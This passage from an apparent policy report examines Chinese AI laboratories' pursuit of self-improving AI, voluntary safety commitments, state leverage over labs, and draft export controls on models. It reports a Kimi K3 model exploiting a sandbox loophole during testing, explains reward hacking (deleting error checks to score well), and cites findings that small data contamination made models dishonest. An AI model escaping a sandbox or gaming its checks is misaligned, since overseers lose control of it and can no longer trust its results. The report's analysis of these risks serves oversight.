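Other Chinese developers share Zhipu's interest in self-improvement. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes them as trying to close the gap with Anthropic, which had said that its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap with five levels of self-improving AI (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). They came from leading universities and technology companies (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). The roadmap describes what these researchers hope to build, so it is little evidence of what their employers have already done.

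Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. A search for "recursive self-improvement" would miss a paper on "self-evolving" agents, and a regulator who wrote a rule around one phrase could miss work described by the other.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has talked more about other subjects than self-improvement. In June he said he wanted to build a lasting AGI organisation in China that would balance basic model training, products and research into new methods, according to Caijing's *Tencent's Chief AI Scientist Yao Shunyu* (2026). In November he warned that AI would soon reach a critical threshold in biology, which could speed up drug discovery but also help people create bioweapons and new pandemics.

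Tencent presented its Hy4 model at about the same time. According to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026), the company said it had removed hacking capabilities and that the model's abilities in biology were well below high-risk thresholds. It also promised to publish a system card, which describes the safety tests, with the weights. For an open model, removing a capability is a better safeguard than teaching the model to refuse, provided users cannot easily train the capability back in. But none of these measures addresses self-improvement, because a model can be poor at hacking and biology and still be very good at designing training runs.

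### From promises to safety departments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance linked to CAICT, the MIIT think tank. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models before release, be more open about safety and study the risks of frontier AI. The commitments set no penalties for breaking them, and companies interpreted them differently.

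Four months later, Alibaba described its safety practices in detail in a report it wrote with a standards institute. The report described one tool that simulates attacks on Alibaba's models and another that automatically generates attacks in several languages. Alibaba's services also use a library of pre-approved answers to common questions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* found the report unusually transparent for a large Chinese developer, but noted that Alibaba's practices mostly served to comply with Chinese rules and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks.

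DeepSeek had signed the same commitments, but it released its V3.2 model in December 2025 without any apparent safety testing, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, since China's filing system requires tests of a public chatbot's answers, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its commitments.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek had since published work on reward hacking, one of the main technical problems in self-improvement. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by deleting a program's error checks to make it run faster. If an agent did this and a laboratory trained the next model on its work, that model might learn to cheat too. Zhipu's correctness checks guard against the simplest form of reward hacking, but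 an agent could still exploit anything the checks leave out.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. Developers who do this usually give a few users access first and add more if nothing goes badly wrong. A staged release is particularly useful for an open-weight model with hacking skills like GLM-5.3's, but it doesn't limit what the developer itself does with the model. Zhipu used GLM-5.3 to rewrite the software on its own servers.

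ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has made the largest organisational change. Its research unit, Seed, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness in October 2026. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), which cites an internal email reported by The Paper, the department will work on safer agents, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on unexpected model behaviour. The Paper called it the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory. (ByteDance had created a separate "data and safety" department by August, but that one grew out of a data team and works largely on training data, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026).)

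Seed began by advertising for ten researchers. It promised them independent testing and computing power comparable to that of the teams that build its frontier models, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The computing power may matter more than the number of staff, because testing an agent that runs experiments requires letting it run many of them. It would also be the easiest promise to break unnoticed when chips are short. ByteDance has not said whether the department can stop a training run or only advise.

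### Red lines and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. It comes much closer than the official framework to specifying when a developer should stop.

The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark risks that nobody should accept. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should add safeguards and restrict the release. Above the red line, the developer should suspend the model's release, its development, or both. The laboratory has used the lines to assess seven areas of risk, including deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems and uncontrolled AI research.

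No model crossed a red line in the first tests, in 2025, and none reached even the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. Those tests are more than a year old and predate Zhipu's agent. The laboratory has since looked at how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, which could happen without anyone training a new model.

In those later tests, contaminating only 1–5% of the data was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Zhipu's human checks could in principle catch contamination at that level. If 1% of the items are bad and staff inspect 500 at random, the chance of missing every bad item is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. But if only 0.1% are bad, the chance of missing them all is about 61%. Both figures assume that staff recognise the bad items they see, which becomes harder as the models get better than the people checking them.

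The framework is voluntary and relies on companies to report themselves if they cross a red line. Paul Triolo points out in a conference report for the Asia Society that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has no evident legal power to demand access to another developer's unreleased models. The laboratory also develops models and does commercial work, so its competitors might not want to show it their best systems.

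### What outsiders have measured

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which regularly compares Chinese and foreign models on cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, testers measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and combine the results in a risk index. The 2025 edition covered 15 developers. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the highest index reached by any model rose in a year.

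| Area of risk | Rise in the highest index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyber attacks | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

These figures describe the worst model in each area, and a 50% higher index does not mean that an escape is 50% more likely. The index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, it peaked early and then fell in some areas, including cyber attacks, so Chinese developers can improve their safeguards.

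In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the increase may come from different tests.

The split fits developers' incentives. Training a model to refuse known kinds of request can reduce misuse, and Chinese regulators already test refusals. Preventing loss of control requires a model to behave well on long tasks when nobody is watching, but no filing office checks whether it does.

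According to Thorbecke, the American firm Frontier Security found that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, exploited a loophole in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) during cybersecurity testing. Moonshot has since taken steps to keep users from using Kimi for cyber attacks, but these would not necessarily stop the model from leaving a sandbox on its own initiative.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assessed companies instead of models. Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators. On existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, no company scored above C-, and most got D or lower. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. The grades depend largely on public documents, so a company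 that did careful work in private would score badly. A regulator who relied on voluntary disclosure would also see only what companies chose to reveal. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and may have chosen strict reviewers.

### A compliance duty or a real concern?

Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, concluded this from conversations at the World AI Conference in July 2026 (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). He found loss of control largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention. Developers already considered the existing rules a burden. Several also argued that American limits on chips make safety worse, because a laboratory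 short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. That may well be true, but developers who want more chips also have an interest in making this argument.

Triolo attended the same conference and was more hopeful. He saw a growing network of institutes and evaluators, and thought the Shanghai AI Laboratory had begun to treat safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo's best examples are research institutes, while Graylin was describing the companies that build most of the leading models.

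Company leaders' public statements are weaker evidence against Graylin than they first appear. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-authored a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", which shows that the company's leadership knows about the problem. But an untrustworthy agent is also a bad product, so DeepSeek would have reason to work on the problem even if Liang never worried about AI escaping control.

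Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies discuss. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, but acknowledged the need for balance. His remarks are closer to an argument for going faster than to a warning. His doubt is also out of date for Zhipu and Moonshot, whose models already work on their own infrastructure and exploit gaps in their test environments.

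Graylin's interviews took place before ByteDance created its new department and before DeepSeek's work on reward hacking attracted attention, so his conclusion may now be too harsh. Seed's recruitment post still supports part of it. Seed gave a commercial reason for safety research, writing that safety would determine whether companies could deploy models at scale. Such reasons can produce good research, but they favour problems that customers would notice.

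### How far could a regulator rely on the companies?

A regulator could probably rely on the laboratories to find and fix faults that make their agents unreliable. The laboratories have the engineers and computers to do this, and a financial interest in doing it. The regulator could also borrow their methods, since DeepSeek and Zhipu know far more than CAC about how an agent cheats or where it gets stuck.

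The Chinese government could not rely on laboratories to stop a self-improvement loop that was working. Zhipu has raised billions of dollars partly to build one, and a pause would disappoint its investors and help its competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Chinese companies compete at least as fiercely, so they are unlikely to do better without an order that applies to all of them.

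Reporting lies somewhere between these cases. A company risks little by telling officials about a fault it has already fixed, but announcing that its agents now do half of the research might attract new rules. A regulator would therefore have to ask, and could start with Zhipu's own account. If engineers review every high-risk change that an agent proposes, the company should be able to list those changes, name the reviewers and say how many changes they rejected. Thousands of approvals and no rejections would suggest that the reviewers were approving changes without reading them.

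## How does the state steer AI, and could it take over the laboratories?

The Chinese government steers AI mainly through money, computing power and public contracts, and it mostly wants to spread AI through the economy. Its main plans contain a single phrase on general AI and nothing on AI that builds its own successors. Some forecasters still expect Beijing to merge or nationalise the leading laboratories if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The government could do this, but it can already direct private companies in many ways, and a takeover might slow the research.

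### What the plans ask for

The "AI+" (AI Plus) initiative is the centre of China's industrial policy on AI. The State Council (2025) released it in August with instructions for six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. The State Council aims for an adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It did not specify whether the rate is a share of people, companies or devices, so a city could probably achieve much of the target by counting phones with a built-in assistant.

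Only one of the plan's numbered paragraphs is about making models more capable. It supports new model architectures, more efficient training and better tests of models' abilities. According to the South China Morning Post, the plan stops short of pursuing AGI, but its ambitions go well beyond immediate applications.

The agent guidelines of May 2026 added no new target. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* presents 70% adoption by 2027 as a goal of the guidelines, but an official explanation translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, traces the figure to AI Plus. More than 700 million people, about half the population, used generative AI in June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Most of them mainly ask it questions, so agent use is probably much lower.

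The National People's Congress approved the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. But the passage on general AI is very short. In Euclera's translation, the planners encourage innovation in agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

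Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the 15th Five-Year Plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the writer Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's collection that the government's 2026 work report left AGI out, which suggests that leaders see it as a longer-term goal. A Caixin commentary, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), calls the Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

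The planners therefore neither aim for self-improving AI nor rule it out. They ask for more efficient training methods and for AI that speeds up scientific research, and a laboratory could cite both when it seeks money to automate its own work. They also want more research on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions. This research would help people check a successor model built by AI agents.

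### State money and public contracts

State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021 (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). The figure covers all industries, so it does not mean the state owns most AI start-ups. But a founder who needs a lot of Chinese money will find it hard to avoid state investors. The national funds include a 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) chip fund set up in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan AI fund set up in 2025.

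DeepSeek is an example of such investment. In October 2026 the company was seeking up to 100 billion yuan, twice its original target, mainly for computing power, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had led the previous round himself to keep control, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

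The state owns a share of DeepSeek but has so far not taken control of it. Even a small share can help regulators, because large investors usually learn about a company's plans. A state fund might hear about a self-improvement project long before CAC does, but it would also profit if the project succeeded.

Public contracts are another incentive. Charles Sun of Yale writes in DigiChina's collection that the Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20% price preference for domestic products. Officials would then treat a Chinese supplier's bid of 100 million yuan as 80 million, so it would beat a foreign bid of 85 million. Sun adds that Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips early because compatibility with domestic hardware has in practice become a condition for large public-sector contracts.

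Local governments also provide office space, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders, according to Graylin and colleagues. Regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, which encourages officials to outdo the national targets. Chongqing's government, for example, wants adoption of smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80% by 2027. It also wants its core AI industry to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030.

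None of these targets rewards an official for noticing that a local laboratory has handed its research to AI agents, and the laboratory would, if anything, improve the city's innovation figures.

### Computing centres, electricity and domestic chips

Local governments have also wasted scarce equipment. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's collection that they raced to build data centres, often without checking whether anyone needed them or the grid could power them. In response, the Five-Year Plan sets out more central planning and a national platform to monitor computing power and send work to idle centres. It also calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" clusters, which suggests the planners had not yet decided to build them.

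Electricity subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had also ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips they had installed.

USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Chinese leaders have not put the same pressure on laboratories over training methods as over the use of domestic hardware. The commission was discussing distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Its observation also matters for self-improvement, because a laboratory that let agents design its training would be changing something officials have mostly left alone.

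### Party organisations, small shareholdings and travel

The Communist Party's rules require a Party organisation wherever there are at least three full members, including in private companies. Such an organisation rarely runs the business, but it gives the Party a way to pass on instructions and hear about problems. How much the Party would learn about a research project depends on whether the organisation's members work on it and understand it.

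The state can also buy a very small share that comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. That seat lets a director ask questions that an ordinary owner of 1% could not. The state used these shares mostly to control online content, but a director with such a seat at an AI laboratory could also ask how many agents it runs and who can stop them.

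But the state can coerce a company without owning it. Between 2020 and 2022, the authorities halted Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. Most AI founders probably remember these cases.

The authorities have also tried to keep expertise in the country. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that travellers might reveal confidential information. Travel limits make it harder for a rival to recruit the people behind a self-improving system, and harder for those people to discuss its dangers with foreign colleagues.

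### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

The state will block a foreign takeover of an AI company even after the buyer owns it, as NDRC did with the agent start-up Manus in April 2026. Manus had raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark in May 2025, then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

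Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again and would delete some users' data from the period since the purchase (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Its founders had taken back control by September, but it was still unclear who would own the company (China Money Network, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*, 2026). Li reported in July that Tencent had been in talks to become the largest shareholder (*Tencent seeks control of Manus*, 2026).

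NDRC reversed a completed deal for a company based abroad. But the announcement came more than seven months after the purchase, and Meta's engineers keep whatever they learned in that time. Takeover review also covers who owns a company, not what it researches, so it would not have stopped Manus from building a self-improving agent under Chinese owners.

### Scarce chips as a brake and a choke point

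Chips may limit self-improvement more than ideas do. Suppose the imaginary Shanghai laboratory has 10,000 chips for research, and each experiment needs 100 of them for a day. It can run 100 experiments a day, whether its agents propose 200 or 20,000. Better agents would still help by choosing more promising experiments or using fewer chips for each one. If they halved the chips needed per experiment, the laboratory could run 200 a day, but it would have to cut chip use further to speed up again.

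This limit affects Chinese laboratories more than American ones. People who work with Huawei's AI chips told Graylin that the chips are roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Engineers also have to spend time adapting models to them. Graylin writes that frontier training in China therefore still relies largely on advanced foreign chips, which laboratories use through partners abroad. Huawei is trying to compensate by connecting more chips, up to 8,192 in its newest system. This helps with training but does less to reduce the cost of running a finished model, which matters for research agents because they have to run all day.

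Scarcity gives the state a way to control laboratories, because attempting self-improvement on a large scale takes chips, a building and a lot of electricity, and officials influence access to all three. They could, for example, favour one laboratory when Huawei's chips are in short supply, or refuse another a grid connection. This is more practical than controlling a laboratory by reading its code, because a large data centre uses too much electricity to escape the power company's notice.

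But officials would need to know what the chips are being used for. A monitoring platform may show that a cluster is busy, but an agent's experiments look much like ordinary research. Chips abroad are harder to monitor. Beijing could order a Chinese company to stop using rented chips in Malaysia, but it could not cut off the power there. If self-improvement made training much more efficient, smaller clusters would be enough, and the choke point would weaken when the state most needed it. American export controls are also a choke point, but one that Beijing does not control.

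### The argument for a takeover

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes how the Chinese state might take over the laboratories. In the scenario, China has too few chips and falls behind the United States, so its leaders begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Over the following year, the best researchers join a group led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and share their discoveries, data and chips. Most new chips go to a secure site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

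The scenario's reasoning is more convincing than its date. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and whoever came second might never catch up. Five laboratories that keep secrets from one another and train similar models would then look wasteful. Merging them would also appeal to leaders who fear any powerful organisation outside the Party's command. A secure site would also make it harder for foreign spies to steal the strongest model.

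Mid-2026 has passed without a takeover, and in the autumn DeepSeek and Zhipu were still raising billions as separate companies. This counts against the scenario's timing more than its logic, because Zhipu's self-improvement loop is still small and leaders have not yet faced the situation the scenario describes. Whether they would then take over the laboratories depends on what they notice, what a merger would gain and how well the state could run the merged laboratory.

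### Would leaders recognise the moment?

China's leaders have missed important developments in AI before. ChatGPT showed in 2022 that China had fallen behind, and the Carnegie Endowment writes that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 seemingly surprised leaders as well. Self-improvement might be harder to spot than either, because a laboratory could go from using agents for a tenth of its research to using them for half without releasing anything.

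Officials have more warning this time, because TC260 has already written about a self-accelerating trend and Zhipu has described its plans to investors. An announcement by an American laboratory would surely get attention in Beijing, even if a Chinese laboratory had quietly reached the same point earlier.

Even if leaders recognised the moment, a merger would not necessarily follow. After ChatGPT, they mainly tried to help companies catch up, and CAC softened its draft rules on generative AI when experts and companies objected. In DigiChina's collection, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes a similar habit, which the Plan calls "trigger-based regulation". Officials let a technology develop and intervene quickly once concrete risks appear. A laboratory that was only getting better at research might not prompt them to intervene.

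### Would pooling the chips help?

Pooling chips would help somewhat. Suppose five laboratories have 20,000 chips each, and each uses half of them to train its main model and half for experiments. If they merged and trained one model of the same size, they would need 10,000 chips for it instead of 50,000 and would have 90,000 left for experiments, 80% more than before. They could also train a much larger model than any laboratory could alone.

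That would be a one-time gain, and the United States would still be far ahead. If five American companies equally shared the 72% of recent AI computing power that Epoch AI attributes to their country, each would have about 14%, more than China's entire 10%. (Chips rented abroad would narrow the gap.)

The merged project would get less out of the chips than this arithmetic suggests, because the laboratories use different chips and software and their data centres are far apart. The national network can send separate experiments to idle centres, but one large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. A takeover might also reduce the supply of chips, because foreign partners that rent advanced chips to a private Chinese company could refuse to rent them to a secret government project, or the US government could make them refuse.

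Secrecy and duplication also have some value, because when five laboratories try different methods, one may succeed where the others fail. A single project that chose the wrong architecture would have no domestic rival to reveal the mistake.

### Could the state keep up the pace?

China's government has run large technical projects successfully, including its space programme, and in the Five-Year Plan it promises a "new whole-of-nation system" for key technologies. Such projects work best when engineers know what they are trying to build. A laboratory searching for new training methods has to change direction often, and each change would take longer if a committee had to approve it.

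The Plan suggests that leaders know this. It makes companies the main force in innovation and gives leading ones more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners, even on state-funded projects. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, explains in DigiChina's collection that many Chinese breakthroughs come from state universities and institutes, which often fail to turn them into products. Nationalising the laboratories would bring them closer to the state institutions that leaders are trying to fix.

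After a takeover, researchers might also leave for other industries or, if they could travel, for other countries. The State Council encourages companies to keep AI talent with shares and stock options, which would then be worth little. Rival teams would need months to agree on common tools, and in a fast race that delay could outweigh the benefits of merging them.

This objection weakens as self-improvement advances. If agents did nearly all the research, the state would need the models, the chips and a few people who understood them, and could do without many of the other staff. A takeover would therefore be most disruptive early on, when it might still affect who wins. It would be easiest later, but by then the leading laboratory might already be far ahead.

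### Why companies and provinces would resist

Graylin found that both central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers. This matters more now that foreign customers account for a growing share of the laboratories' revenue. After a takeover, the state might have to replace that income as well as the private investment.

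The provinces could also lose from a national project at one site. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou, Tencent in Shenzhen, and Zhipu and Moonshot in Beijing. The project would take jobs, tax revenue and prestige from most of these cities, whose leaders are judged on all three. These leaders could not defy a direct order from Xi, but they could argue over the terms, delay the transfer of staff and equipment, or keep some chips for local companies.

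Competition has served the central government well, too. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and the government had not picked it in advance as a national champion. If Beijing had merged the laboratories in 2023, it would probably have put a larger company such as Baidu in charge, and DeepSeek's methods might never have been tried.

For these reasons, leaders who became alarmed about self-improvement would more likely start with measures short of nationalisation. They could give most of the new chips to two or three laboratories, require them to share certain results, and put officials and security staff inside them. The companies would keep their names, founders and investors. A full takeover would become much more likely if this arrangement failed, for example because a founder hid a breakthrough from the state or an American laboratory pulled far ahead.

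Either arrangement would let officials see unreleased models, which CAC's filing system does not. But if the state ran the project, the officials responsible for stopping a dangerous training run would work for the same leaders who had ordered it to go faster. A regulator that does not depend on an independent company's success can at least fine the company or shut it down.

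## Who may release or export the strongest models?

Chinese laboratories can still publish their strongest models, but since 16 October 2026 they may have to register a release with MOFCOM first. On that day, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with thresholds aimed at the largest and most capable models. The proposal would mostly not restrict open releases, and it would not affect a model that stays on its developer's computers in China.

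### Why laboratories publish their weights

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives two reasons why Chinese start-ups give away the weights of models that were expensive to train. First, they need investors and skilled staff, and DeepSeek's success showed that an open release can attract the attention that brings both. Second, they have too few chips to serve many users while training the next model. If other companies run the model on their own machines, the start-up needs no chips for those users.

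Companies can also earn money from open models. Moonshot seeks a share of the revenue from outside companies that run its models, and Alibaba has copied the idea. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term prospects of such business models as uncertain.

Companies with many servers have less reason to publish their models' weights. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, probably to win customers for its cloud business, though it returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8. Companies can therefore close their models without an order from Beijing. A laboratory whose agents had become good at designing better models would have a strong reason to keep them closed, because publishing the weights would give every competitor the same agents.

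### What the state gains and what it cannot take back

*Two Loops* (Luong 2026) describes how open models help China's AI industry grow. Low prices and free weights attract users around the world, who adapt the models, and the improved versions attract more users. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Webster adds that foreign users may buy Chinese cloud services or view China more favorably. Cheap Chinese models also press American companies to lower their prices, which may appeal to Chinese leaders who resent American chip controls.

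Xi called for "open source and openness" in his July 2026 speech, but Webster warns against reading this as unconditional support. Xi next turned to security and control, and the phrase dates from China's 2017 AI plan, which predates modern language models. Stanford HAI also sees no guarantee that state support for open models will continue.

The main risk is that nobody can recall a published model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user, fix a flaw or switch the model off. CAC could order Moonshot to stop offering Kimi K3, but that would not affect a copy in Brazil. If a published model could do AI research, anyone with enough chips could set it to work on a successor without oversight from a Chinese ethics committee or inspector. The cost would exclude most hobbyists, but not large companies or governments. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions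 of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to mobilise people in China, with or without AI. He thinks a serious cyber attack or an AI-designed pathogen is more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they might only tell developers to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data.

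Several Chinese experts also told Webster that because American laboratories are ahead, they would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release. This is a weak defence against the dangers of self-improvement. The best Chinese models are only about three months behind on one broad measure, and an American laboratory might not disclose problems with an internal model. A self-improving system could also do damage before its developer had published anything.

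Framework 3.0 is of limited help in deciding whether to release a model, because its red lines on open-source models concern downloading and using them. They might protect a hospital from a bad model, but a laboratory could not use them to judge when its own model is too dangerous to release.

### The talks of July 2026

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. A later Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), said the restrictions could also cover unreleased models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says that MOFCOM led the talks, which began in June and also involved the state planning agency. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping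 the most capable future models inside China. Nothing had been decided, and the only known proposal was an unofficial one from a group of legal scholars.

Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that regulators were also consulting chip companies. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer discussed three priorities Beijing was trying to balance: competitive models, security risks and controllability.

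Officials' interest in unreleased models matters most for self-improvement. They cannot limit foreign access to a model unless they know that it exists and roughly what it can do, so MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, had a reason to ask about internal models that CAC's filing system does not cover. It is unclear how much the companies told the ministry.

### The draft catalogue of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A revision in July 2025 added battery manufacturing methods, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). In Announcement No. 48 (2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 more entries, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of these technologies and require licences for the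 other 26.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describe some of the AI entries.

| Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | AI that generates and mutates malicious code; core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data; agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work |
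| Restricted | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities; designs for stacked AI chips; voiceprint recognition |

An industry researcher, Zhao Qiuyan, told Global Times that the draft prohibits exports of "core" large models and restricts exports of "important" ones. The draft sets three tests for large models, any one of which is enough: training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten models.

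The prohibition on agents depends on whom an agent serves, not how capable it is. It would cover even a fairly simple agent that manages a defence ministry's network. An agent that designs better models for a private laboratory would be exempt unless it also worked for a protected customer or another entry covered its technology.

### What counts as an export

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a bank in Malaysia wanted to use a restricted Chinese model, how the rules applied would depend on where the model ran and who controlled the computers.

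| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers the bank's questions through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model in its own cloud in Malaysia | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Installs the model on the bank's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Export with an automatic licence |
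| Helps the bank use weights that are already public | Outside the controls, unless it also transfers unpublished technology |

Under an automatic licence, the developer would have to report the export but could go ahead almost at once. MOFCOM would also offer this route to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, and to joint research using foreign resources. The imaginary Shanghai laboratory could therefore probably move its research agents to its own data centre in Malaysia with little delay. The agents could then train successors there, largely out of Chinese officials' reach.

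The licences are only a proposal, but since 16 October companies have had to register with MOFCOM before they export any technology listed in the draft catalogue. They must identify the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. Exports that had started but not finished by 16 October must also be registered. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, but the duty to register lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

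Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign buyer take control of the company that owns it. MOFCOM can also require registration in other cases. If the rule on foreign takeovers had existed in 2025 and the draft had listed Manus' technology, officials might have learned of Manus' sale to Meta before the deal closed and not had to undo it months later. But the company decides whether its technology is covered, as with the ethics rules.

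*China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that by 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad. It cites a social media account linked to CCTV. The article calls this an "approval", but the announcement only requires companies to submit information and does not describe a safety test they have to pass.

Open releases have also continued. The weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox. The draft would restrict exports of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, yet a model capable of it became available to everyone within a week of the announcement.

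### Do Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro meet the tests?

Kimi K3 meets at least one of the three tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro probably meets none today. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its reported 2.8 trillion parameters, and V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion.

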